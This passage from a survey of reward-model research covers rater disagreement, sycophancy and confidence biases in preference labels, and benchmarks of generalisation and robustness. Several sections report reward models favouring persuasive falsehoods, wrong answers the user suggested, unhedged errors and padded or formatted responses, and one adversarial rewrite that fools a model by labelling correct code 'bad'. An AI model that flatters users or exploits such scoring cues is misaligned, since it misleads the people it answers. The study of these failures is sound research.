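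However, Borda count can rank a response below one that nearly everyone likes less. Suppose raters compare nine responses to a prompt, the most that InstructGPT's raters ranked. If 88% put A just above B, while 12% put B first and A last, Borda count ranks B higher. This case is extreme, but it might arise if a small group finds a popular answer offensive.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompts with one correct answer from prompts with several, and responses that differ in substance from paraphrases. These distinctions help show where the reply holds. It is strongest when there is one correct answer and the responses differ in substance. If the responses are paraphrases, raters may disagree a lot, but it hardly matters which response they prefer. The reply is weakest when a prompt has several good answers that differ in substance, as with advice,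 humour, political questions and borderline requests that a model might refuse.

Even where the reply holds, it only establishes that there is something to recover, and raters may still share mistakes about it.

### Scores that allow for disagreement

If raters differ, a reward model could represent the difference instead of averaging it away. In principle, an ordinary reward model already does some of this, because a pair of responses that divides raters should end up with a small gap between its scores. But when Zhang and colleagues compared pairs that divided raters with pairs on which they agreed, the divisive pair had the smaller gap only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This was true even when they trained the model on every rater's label and not just the majority's.

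Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, it outputs an average μ and a spread s, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. A response that half of the raters love and half hate should get a large spread. Zhang and colleagues trained a similar model that also used ties and the strength of each preference. Together with a variant that predicts the distribution of ratings from 1 to 5, it identified the divisive pair 58% to 65% of the time and was about as accurate as ordinary reward models at predicting choices. That is an improvement, but still a weak signal.

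Padmakumar and colleagues keep a single score and change the loss. They have a language model judge each pair of responses several times, and require a wider gap between the two scores when its judgments agree. They report a better match with people's overall preferences, though the method relies on the language model's judgments varying on the same pairs that divide people.

A predicted spread of scores is useful only if the developer decides how to use it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF labels, some of which favoured helpful responses and others harmless ones. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher on 25% of these prompts. A model that predicted a distribution of scores did so on 32% when the researchers ranked responses by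 the average. When they ranked by the first percentile, a pessimistic estimate of how good a response might be, this fell to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The improvement therefore came from choosing a cautious ranking rule, not from predicting a distribution alone. The researchers had also used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data, because with the original labels the applicable standard could be inferred from the prompt.

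Ranking cautiously, by the first percentile, suits defending against jailbreaks, but it gives a small minority something close to a veto. On a political question, it would favour an answer that offends nobody, which may be empty. Ranking by the average, the majority or the worst-off group would favour different answers, and the labels don't determine which rule is right.

Another approach is to give the reward model information about the user, so that it can score the same response differently for different people. In the three-response example, it could score A highest for the 60% who like it best and B highest for the rest, without a vote. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on personalised models relied on simulated disagreements, which are much tidier than real ones. PRISM's profiles allow tests on real people, but a reward model will have few or no labels from a new user.

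Personalising also can't help where one rule has to apply to everyone, such as a rule on whether a model should explain how to pick a lock. It also makes shared mistakes harder to separate from tastes. A reward model personalised to a user who distrusts vaccines will give a high score to an answer that shares that distrust, unless the developer puts accuracy before what the user likes.

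## What reward models pick up from the labels

The optimistic view predicts that a trained reward model's scores will mostly follow quality, even on pairs that raters judged wrongly, while the pessimistic view predicts that they will reproduce the raters' systematic errors. The scores could also follow a surface cue such as length more closely than any rater does, which would be a problem for both views. If there is often no single standard of quality, the experiments are harder to interpret, because careful raters may disagree about whether a change made a response better.

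### Changing one feature at a time

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that a correlation in the labels doesn't show that a network uses it. For example, the word "never" is correlated with contradiction in MNLI, a large dataset for teaching networks to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. To test whether a network relies on such a cue, they have one language model rewrite an example to remove it. A short program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the relationship between the sentences hasn't changed. If the network's probability for the associated label falls across many such edits, the network relies on the cue. The test confirmed nine of ten candidate cues for a network called BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which was trained on the same data. It confirmed none for a task about judging sentiment.

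Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons for testing reward models, and found surface cues that correlate with the preferred responses. They did not test whether any reward model relies on these cues.

The same kind of edit can be used to test a reward model by comparing its scores for the original and edited responses. But the change in score means little without knowing how the ordinary raters who supply labels react to the same edit, and how careful raters react when they have time to check. This table uses invented numbers for an edit that adds 200 words that contribute nothing. A score increase of 0.3 points corresponds to choosing the padded version 57% of the time.

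| Careful raters | Ordinary raters | Reward model | What the model has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Quality |
| 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 | The raters' error |
| 0 | +0.3 | +1.0 | The raters' error, exaggerated |
| 0 | 0 | +0.7 | A surface cue that no rater favours |

It is hard to change one feature of an answer without changing others. Making an answer vaguer, for example, usually changes its length too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, address this by having a language model rewrite each answer twice. For vagueness, the first rewrite touches on many aspects of the topic without detail on any. The second starts from that version and goes deeper into the most relevant aspect. The two are roughly the same length, so a difference in their scores is hard to attribute to length.

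### Agreement and confidence in the labels

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in the labels of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

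P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, and α measures how strongly raters' choices depended on that feature. With the other features equal, a single feature changed the chance of a response being the preferred one by about 6 percentage points at most. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose a response.

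This was the standard evidence that human labels teach sycophancy, but it doesn't distinguish sycophancy from correctly agreeing with a user who is right, which users often are. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid, then place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. On test examples, the model's judgments about inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time.

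They applied this to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers acted as the user. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on answers that usually came from two different models. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four responses. The last column of the table leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Share choosing the more agreeable response, if they differed |
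|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Raters leaned only slightly towards agreement, and hardly at all in Community Alignment, where the gap between the "more" and "less" columns was slightly negative for invalid moral claims. In HH-RLHF the lean was mostly harmless, with a gap of 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. The Chatbot Arena results are more worrying because the gap was larger for invalid moral and interpersonal claims (23.4 points) than for valid factual ones (14.2 points). Its overall gap also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 points when they were high.

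Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the bias towards flattery in the labels depends on the raters, the material they rate and their instructions, and doesn't reflect a general preference. Their comparison doesn't control for other differences between responses, so some of the gap may come from agreeable responses being better in other ways. They also suggest that correct labels can mislead a reward model. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will correctly favour agreement, and the model may learn that agreement is good in general.

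Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people can resist a persuasive falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access compared a response arguing for the misconception with one correcting it with an explanation. They mostly chose the correction, but did so less often for misconceptions that the chatbot Claude 2 had rated more plausible. The crowdworkers were not users who held the misconception, so their errors came from the argument rather than from pleasure in hearing their own opinion repeated.

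Confidence has a similar effect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated texts that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive texts, and assertiveness also affected which errors they reported. Their overall preferences reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency. Asking raters to list each response's errors therefore wouldn't fully correct a preference for confident prose, because the lists would have some of the same bias.

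### How reward models score agreement and doubt

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on a mix of human and AI judgements, on the same misconceptions. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure overstates the problem because the bare corrections gave no detail and the researchers had picked each falsehood from 4,096 attempts for its high score on a related reward model.

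In a further test, the researchers placed before the conversation a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic responses from a set of candidates. The network could evidently identify truthful responses better than its ordinary scores suggested. This supports both the optimists' claim that pretraining supplies the concept of truth and the pessimists' claim that preference training doesn't reliably make the score track truthfulness.

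Newer reward models still have the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it had scored the right answer highest, then added an answer suggested by the user.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
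| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

A model unaffected by suggestions would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. DeBERTa seems more unreliable than deferential, since it often failed to favour the right answer even when the user had suggested it. AllenAI-Llama-8B does look deferential. On questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion, it almost always agreed with a right suggestion, but it also agreed with a wrong one 58% of the time.

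Fein and colleagues tested how five reward models respond to expressed uncertainty by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model should prefer a hedged wrong answer to an unhedged one. All five did the opposite, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged. The position of an answer in a list also affected every model's scores, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

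These tests compare reward models' scores with a standard of good answers, not with the judgments of the people who supplied the labels. They show that the scores diverge from quality, but can't show whether the models copied the raters' bias or exaggerated it. Hosking and colleagues' results make it likely that at least some of the penalty for hedging came from the raters.

### How a small bias grows

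Logan Riggs (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, examined an older reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. Riggs used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal signals into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded to the phrase "I don't know", and switching it off raised one response's score by 1.2 points. To compare this effect with the labels, a commenter counted the phrase in the training pairs. It appeared only in the rejected response in 230 pairs and only in the preferred one in 165. Those counts imply a penalty of about 0.33 points, roughly a quarter of the 1.2 points Riggs found.

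The comparison is only suggestive, because Riggs was looking at the responses the feature affected most and the commenter's counts don't control for anything else. Other features were just as crude. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and so did having the assistant say the user was right. Web addresses lowered scores so much that responses containing them could rank below an irrelevant fact about Paris. But the features never accounted for the whole difference in score, and Riggs agreed with commenters that this was a weak model that may have behaved more sensibly on ordinary responses.

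A reward model can exaggerate a bias by fitting the labels well. Suppose raters' choices depend on quality plus a small preference for length, worth b points per 100 words, and that longer responses in the training data are better by an average of c points per 100 words because they leave less out. If the model can detect quality only through length, it will learn to add roughly b + c points per 100 words, because that best predicts the raters' choices.

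With b at 0.1 and c at 0.3, 200 words of useless padding would gain 0.2 points from raters and about 0.8 from the reward model. Even if raters did not favour length, the model would still give the padding about 0.6 points. Better raters alone would therefore not remove the length cue. The model would need to detect quality directly, or be trained on enough pairs in which the longer response is worse.

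Length was the first such cue to attract wide attention. By 2024, Singhal and colleagues, among others, had documented reward models' reliance on it. Verhoeven and colleagues cite that work and later papers as evidence that a simple metric rewarding surface features can often replace a reward model in RLHF with little loss. Random label errors can increase the reliance on length, as they did at moderate swap rates in Wu's label-swapping experiment.

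Developers have since chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. Using school maths problems, Fein and colleagues compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with two correct answers, one of about 171 words and one padded to about 477. A model with no length bias should favour the correct answer equally often in both cases. DeBERTa favoured the short correct answer over the incorrect one no more often than chance, but usually favoured the padded one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to favour the incorrect answer when the correct one was padded.

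Length now has little effect on scores in ordinary use. Fein and colleagues used the five reward models to score 64 answers to each of 512 prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the models, so length accounted for about 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked.

### What reward models memorise and what they carry over

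Edits show whether a model relies on a cue that someone has thought to test. Verhoeven and colleagues worked from the other direction, and asked which features of real pairs predict where a reward model succeeds. They used an adaptation of Feldman's measure called counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation = average P(chosen over rejected) when the pair is in the training data − average P(chosen over rejected) when it is held out

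A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.9 gets the same score, 0.05, as a pair with averages of 0.3 and 0.25, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately.

They used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment. In each of the 25 training runs per dataset, they held out either all of a rater's pairs or none, so no model was tested on a rater whose choices it had trained on. The models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and made three passes over the data. Accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one pass, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, and ended at 63% and 69%. The researchers deliberately trained past the peak, so these models probably memorised more than a developer's would.

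Software then labelled every response with 84 features, including its length, politeness, emotional tone and whether it refused the request. The researchers added what the datasets recorded about raters and conversations, and trained a small network to predict both averages from the combined data. The table shows how much, on average, some groups of features moved those predictions.

| Group of features | PRISM, seen in training | PRISM, held out | Community, seen in training | Community, held out |
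|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly raters preferred the chosen response | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which language model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| The rater's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The models memorised easy pairs. When a rater strongly preferred one response, training on the pair made the models much more confident about that pair, but in PRISM a strong preference hardly helped them with pairs they hadn't seen. Verhoeven and colleagues call this memorisation misallocated, because memorising should be most useful for subtle or unusual pairs. They built strength of preference into the training loss for PRISM, which probably explains part of the result. Community Alignment is better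 evidence because the models never received the strength of preference directly, and the researchers estimated it from prompts that several people had answered.

In PRISM, the most important feature was which of 21 language models had written each response. The reward models were not given the language models' names, so they must have relied on something in the text. Their ranking of the 21 models was close to the raters' own, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs when a rater had chosen a response from a usually unpopular model over one from a popular model.

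Verhoeven and colleagues see this as a shortcut based on writing style. That may be right, but a perfect judge of quality would show a similar pattern. Popular models presumably write better responses on the whole, so a rater who prefers the usually weaker model's response is more likely to be wrong. Rewriting the same content in another model's style would distinguish the two explanations.

Every response in Community Alignment came from the same language model, so reward models trained on it could not use this cue. They did badly on held-out pairs from raters with no more than a secondary education, and had to memorise those raters' choices in training. These raters wrote English as well as the others and discussed similar topics, but nearly all of them were recruited in a second wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues treat the poor results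 as an artefact of how the dataset was assembled. But education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so these raters may instead have wanted something different from a chatbot. That would have been hard for the models to learn, because they had no information about who was rating and most of their training data came from other people.

A response's length and its compliance with the user's request affected the models' preferences more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. The models tended to favour the longer or more complex of two new responses, and memorised the cases in which a rater had chosen the shorter one. The most memorised pairs in PRISM included some in which the rater chose a one-word response. The models also favoured responses that did what the user asked, and had to memorise the cases in which raters preferred a refusal. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that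 the models apply these rules too widely to new pairs, since a short answer or a refusal is sometimes better.

Sycophancy contributed little. One form of it, accepting the user's framing without question, made held-out predictions worse when only the chosen response did it, so these reward models had not learned a general rule that accepting the user's framing is good. This fits the weak preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in Community Alignment. Fein and colleagues measured something different, by having users suggest wrong answers.

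The researchers warn that all these results show associations, not causes. Showing that a reward model relies on a feature would require changing its internal representation of that feature and checking whether the score changes. The estimates are also noisy, with only five held-out runs per pair. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave much the same results, but the researchers don't extend the claim to models above 10 billion parameters.

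### The style of particular language models

Fein and colleagues looked for sensitivity to writing style in stronger reward models, using a measure that doesn't need to know who wrote a response. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and the probability is higher for text that resembles its own. For a language model m, a prompt x and a response y, they calculate

s(m) = log P_m(y | x) / (length of y in bytes)

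and subtract the median of the same quantity for the other language models in a panel of ten. The result is high when y is unusually typical of model m and not just easy to predict in general. They then correlated it with the scores that each of the five reward models gave to 4,800 responses from 24 language models.

The correlations averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in size, depending on the reward model. For some individual language models, each reward model also had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size, positive for some styles and negative for others. These correlations correspond to about 1% of the variation in how responses ranked on average, and 4% to 16% for those language models. The best reward models were at least as sensitive as the old DeBERTa model.

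The correlation has the same ambiguity as Verhoeven and colleagues' result, because good responses may resemble the output of good language models. It also pools responses to different prompts, although a reward model's scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. If one language model's style suits cookery questions and those questions happen to score highly, a correlation will appear even if style doesn't affect any single comparison. The 16% is therefore better treated as an upper estimate.

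In these tests, length, hedging, position, user suggestions and model style still affected the scores of strong reward models. Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of the first three with a simple change to a model's internal signals. The same method failed on user suggestions because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. They expect it to fail on style for a similar reason.

### How much of the score could be quality

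The clearest sign that reward models learn more than surface cues from labels comes from testing one before and after it trained on them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained on three datasets and the other on those three plus the preference dataset HH-RLHF. GPT-4 marked each response in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were the qualities the dataset is meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive tone. The researchers estimated how many points each feature added to a response's score, with the others held constant.

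Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, and the bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. Training therefore moved the scores towards harmlessness, one of the intended targets, and made them depend less on eloquence, a surface cue. When a language model reworded a sample of the responses without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Changes in tone accounted for some of the drop. The odds of a new misranking rose by 12% to 13% when the preferred response became less positive or the rejected one became more positive.

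The trained model still contradicted the human label on 26% of the pairs it had trained on. Revel and colleagues compared these pairs with GPT-4's choice of the more helpful or harmless response.

| Effect of training on HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| The model matched the label before and after | 48% | 86% |
| It came to match the label | 26% | 74% |
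| It contradicted the label before and after | 18% | 34% |
| It came to contradict the label | 8% | 47% |

Where the reward model consistently disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 usually did too. If the pairs on which GPT-4 gave a preference were spread evenly over the four rows, a rough calculation puts its agreement at about 70% with the human labels and 77% with the reward model. The higher agreement with the reward model would make sense if the model had averaged out some of the raters' random errors.

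This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic view in real preference data, but it depends on GPT-4's judgments being reliable. GPT-4 found no difference between the responses in 73% of pairs, and other language models sometimes marked the features differently. Both networks also learned from large amounts of text before preference training, so they may be biased towards the same surface cues.

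The other studies put only loose limits on how much of a reward model's behaviour could reflect quality. Verhoeven and colleagues' features together explained 52% of the variation in held-out predictions for PRISM and 38% for Community Alignment. The features include how strongly raters felt, which isn't in the text, and compliance, which is often a real merit, so these figures don't measure the share due to surface cues. The unexplained 48% and 62% could partly reflect quality, but they also include noise and any unmeasured cues.

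Sharma and colleagues' 23 features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices in HH-RLHF, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model (roughly 72%). But truthfulness was one of the features, so this doesn't show that surface cues alone would predict the choices this well. It also doesn't show that the reward model uses the same features, since two predictors with those accuracies could disagree on more than half of the pairs.

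No single cue comes close to explaining most of a reward model's scores. Length accounts for about 1% of the variation among answers to one prompt, and style for about 1% on average. These averages can be small even though reward models often fail the tests of user suggestions, because in ordinary pairs a cue seldom favours the worse answer. When a user has suggested a wrong answer, the cue does favour the worse answer, and even the best of the five reward models followed it about a quarter of the time.

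## How generalisation to new inputs is tested

Developers also need tests further from the training data, because ordinary pairs mostly hide a reward model's reliance on surface cues. They can change the raters, the prompts, the language models that write the responses, or the task. Each change removes some pattern that the reward model may have been using instead of quality.

### Held-out pairs and their ceiling

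The test closest to the training data is accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Even an ideal reward model would score well below 100% on these pairs, because raters disagree. If a share p of raters would choose A over B, and p is above one half, a reward model that ranks A higher will match a new rater's label with probability p, which is the best any reward model can do on that pair. The maximum expected accuracy on the whole test set is the average of these probabilities over all its pairs.

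Developers rarely know p for each pair, but they often know how often two raters agree, which on a single pair is p² + (1 − p)². If a is the average agreement rate, then

a ≤ ceiling ≤ ½ + √((a − ½)/2)

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the highest accuracy any reward model could reach in predicting their labels is between 72.6% and 83.6%. The limit is 72.6% if raters are unanimous on some pairs of responses and evenly divided on the rest, and 83.6% if every pair divides them in the same proportion. The reward models matched 72.4% of the labels from raters they had trained on, so they may have been about as accurate as possible or about 11 points short. Collecting many labels on each of a few hundred pairs would narrow this range by showing how evenly each pair divides people.

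### New raters, prompts and response models

In the cross-validation of InstructGPT's reward model, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on the held-out group of raters than on the four groups used in training. That drop measures how much of the accuracy came from learning particular raters' preferences. For example, if only one group likes bullet points, a reward model trained on the other four will be less accurate on that group. Copying a taste that half of all raters share, however, counts as success in this test.

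Dividing raters at random also leaves similar people on both sides. Verhoeven and colleagues split the data this way, keeping each rater's pairs together, but recommend also holding out whole groups of users, or every response from certain language models. All 21 of PRISM's language models appear on both sides of their split, so a reward model that recognises a popular model's style gains as much in testing as in training. Recognising style can't help with PRISM's pairs from after the opening message, where both responses come from the same language model. The team's reward models did worse on those pairs, and the gap was largest on pairs they had trained on. This would be expected if the reward models relied on style, but two responses from one language model may also just be closer in quality.

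If a developer randomly splits the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses to one prompt, nearly every response in the test pairs will also appear in training. A reward model that has memorised that A beat B and B beat C can then rank A above C without evaluating either response. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs on one side of the split prevents this.

### How a length cue passes an ordinary test

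None of these splits removes a cue that works for most raters, prompts and language models. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, and the better response is longer in 800 of them and shorter in 200. The table compares three hypothetical reward models on this set and on a balanced set with 500 pairs of each kind.

| Reward model | Correct when the better response is longer | Correct when it is shorter | Ordinary test set | Balanced test set |
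|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by length alone | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Judges quality and ignores length | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Judges quality but adds a large bonus for length | 95% | 40% | 84% | 67.5% |

The reward model that ignores length ranks last on the ordinary set, behind one that only counts words, but first on the balanced set. A developer can find this out without collecting new labels by reporting accuracy separately for the 800 pairs and the 200. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 40% from 75%.

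Length is easy to count, but a developer who doesn't know which cue to look for has to change many things at once and see where the reward model fails.

### GENIES

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic attempt to test generalisation to new inputs in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. Developers want to know whether a reward model trained on tasks people can judge will also work on tasks they can't, but nobody can measure that directly. Clymer and colleagues proposed measuring generalisation across loosely similar changes, such as from easy to hard maths, where the right answers are known.

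"Generalization Analogies" tests reward models on 69 distribution shifts, each made up of a source dataset and a target dataset. Every dataset pairs instructions with one response that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. The reward model is trained only on the source, then its accuracy is measured on the target. ChatGPT wrote about a third of the datasets entirely, and most of the others mix generated and existing text. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with the labels 94% of the time on average.

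The shifts fall into eight categories. Six are simply large changes: a different skill, better responses, harder questions, stranger tasks, another language or encoding, or another setting (for example, writing an exam question about history instead of answering one). The other two test for particular failures, namely whether the reward model favours responses with unwanted human traits, such as common reasoning mistakes, and whether it relies on surface cues.

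The main reward model started from LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on pairs with LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. They also trained the network on the target task itself to find out what it was capable of.

Reward models generalised well across many of the large changes. After training only on Python problems, the reward model ranked 84% or 90% of US history pairs correctly (the paper gives both figures). Reward models did much worse on the probing shifts. For the "before training" column below, the researchers picked the response to which the pretrained network assigned the higher probability.

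| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After training | If trained on the target task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 41% | 59% | 94% |
| Python | Science questions that request a wrong answer | 18% | 42% | 95% |
| Maths | Instructions with a reward offered for disobeying | 48% | 46% | 92% |
| Pattern puzzles | Reasoning questions that people tend to get wrong | 37% | 13% | 100% |
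| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 14% | 12% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Chances to copy a user's mistake | 52% | 94% | 97% |

Python problems contain no popular misconceptions, so the reward model must have learned to favour misconceptions from pretraining rather than from its training labels. This complicates the optimists' argument that pretraining supplies the right concepts, because it supplies human errors as well. Training on Python improved the scores in the first two rows, but left them far from what the network could do.

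Across all the shifts, the reward model's choice matched the pretrained network's on 70% of target pairs and the correct answer on only 66%. The reward model may have learned to favour probable text, since correct answers are usually more predictable than wrong ones. Clymer and colleagues tested this by checking whether it made more of the same mistakes as the pretrained network when probable text had been a better guide during training, but the correlation was only 0.2. They suggest instead that the reward model picks up whatever is common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, but describe their evidence as weak.

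The researchers then selected 15 varied shifts on which ordinary training had done badly as a benchmark for other methods. The best method was Mass Mean Shift, which leaves the network unchanged. It subtracts the average internal signals for bad responses from the average for good ones, then scores each new response by how well its signals line up with the difference. It still scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. Because the researchers chose these shifts for their difficulty, that proportion doesn't estimate how often reward models fail on new tasks in general.

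When Clymer and colleagues trained and tested on the same task, LoRA reached 94% accuracy and Mass Mean Shift 86%. Mass Mean Shift did better on the 15 shifts, where the test data differed from the training data, so a developer who had chosen by held-out accuracy on the original task would have picked the method that generalised worse. Most of the reversal comes from a single shift, in which the preferred response was always the shorter one in the training data and always the longer one in the test data. LoRA learned to prefer shorter responses, a pattern that Mass Mean Shift mostly didn't pick up.

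That failure persisted even when a tenth of the training examples came from the target dataset. For most of the other shifts the researchers tried this with, adding six target examples to a training set of 650 completely changed the result. Developers who know where a reward model fails may therefore be able to fix it with a few examples. But a test may not involve much of a shift if the training data happened to include a few examples like those in the test.

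### Rewriting an old benchmark

Most later tests have scored already trained reward models on a fixed set of prompts. Researchers who do this choose the test data but not the training data, and often can't tell how much the two differ. The first widely used benchmark of this kind was *RewardBench* (2024), which pairs a better and a worse response to prompts about chat, reasoning and safety. By March 2025 the best reward models scored 95% or more on it, according to *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025).

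Wu and colleagues suspected that some of this was overfitting. They rewrote RewardBench's prompts and responses in 28 ways that shouldn't change which response is better, so the original labels still applied. Some changes are trivial, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate real use, with typos, paraphrases by a language model, or a translation into Spanish and back. The table gives results for a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way.

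| Prompts | Accuracy on the originals | Accuracy after rewriting | Points lost to paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

Except on safety prompts, paraphrasing caused a much smaller fall than the average rewrite. Some of the other rewrites are designed to mislead, such as one that adds the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the faulty one. The overall fall therefore depends heavily on which rewrites the researchers included, and the figures for paraphrasing are a better guide to ordinary use.

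One of the rewrites revealed a flaw in RewardBench. In its maths pairs, the right answer always appeared in a LaTeX box and the wrong one under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. Some reward models had evidently relied on the format as well as the maths, which inflated their benchmark scores.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since applied reWordBench to reward models built on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Tests of this kind take few resources to run, but a reward model can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that ranked responses by word count would give nearly the same rankings after typos were added, even though word count is a poor measure of quality.

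### Controlling style

Benchmarks have often used a strong language model to write the better response and a weak one to write the worse, so a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write both responses for about four-fifths of the prompts and made sure one was wrong. For chat, they prompted it to add factual errors to a correct answer. For maths and code, they sampled many answers and kept one that passed the checks and one that failed. The remaining prompts are harmful requests, for which an uncensored model wrote the harmful response.

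Each response also comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A pair is "normal" if both responses have the same style, "easy" if the right answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" if the wrong one does. In the chat section, a concise answer is about 40 tokens (roughly short words or pieces of words) and a detailed wrong one is about 400.

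Liu and colleagues give an example in which a reward model scored three versions of a sentence about Schrödinger's cat. The correct version, which said the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Padding the wrong sentence with a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

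In October 2024 a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 70.1% over all the pairs and 46.6% on the hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. The hard pairs may make the problem look slightly worse than it is, since some users prefer a full explanation with one error to a single correct sentence. The scores are also two years old, and newer reward models may do considerably better.

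Researchers still use the hard pairs to test for style bias. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) identified ten internal features that responded to Markdown in each of six reward models, and switched them off. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose by 7.3 points on average, and overall performance did not suffer. So on some pairs, the models already contained information about which answer was better, but the formatting had more influence on the score.

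### Unseen prompts and more candidates

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the older benchmark's recycled prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The six sections cover factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), and ties.

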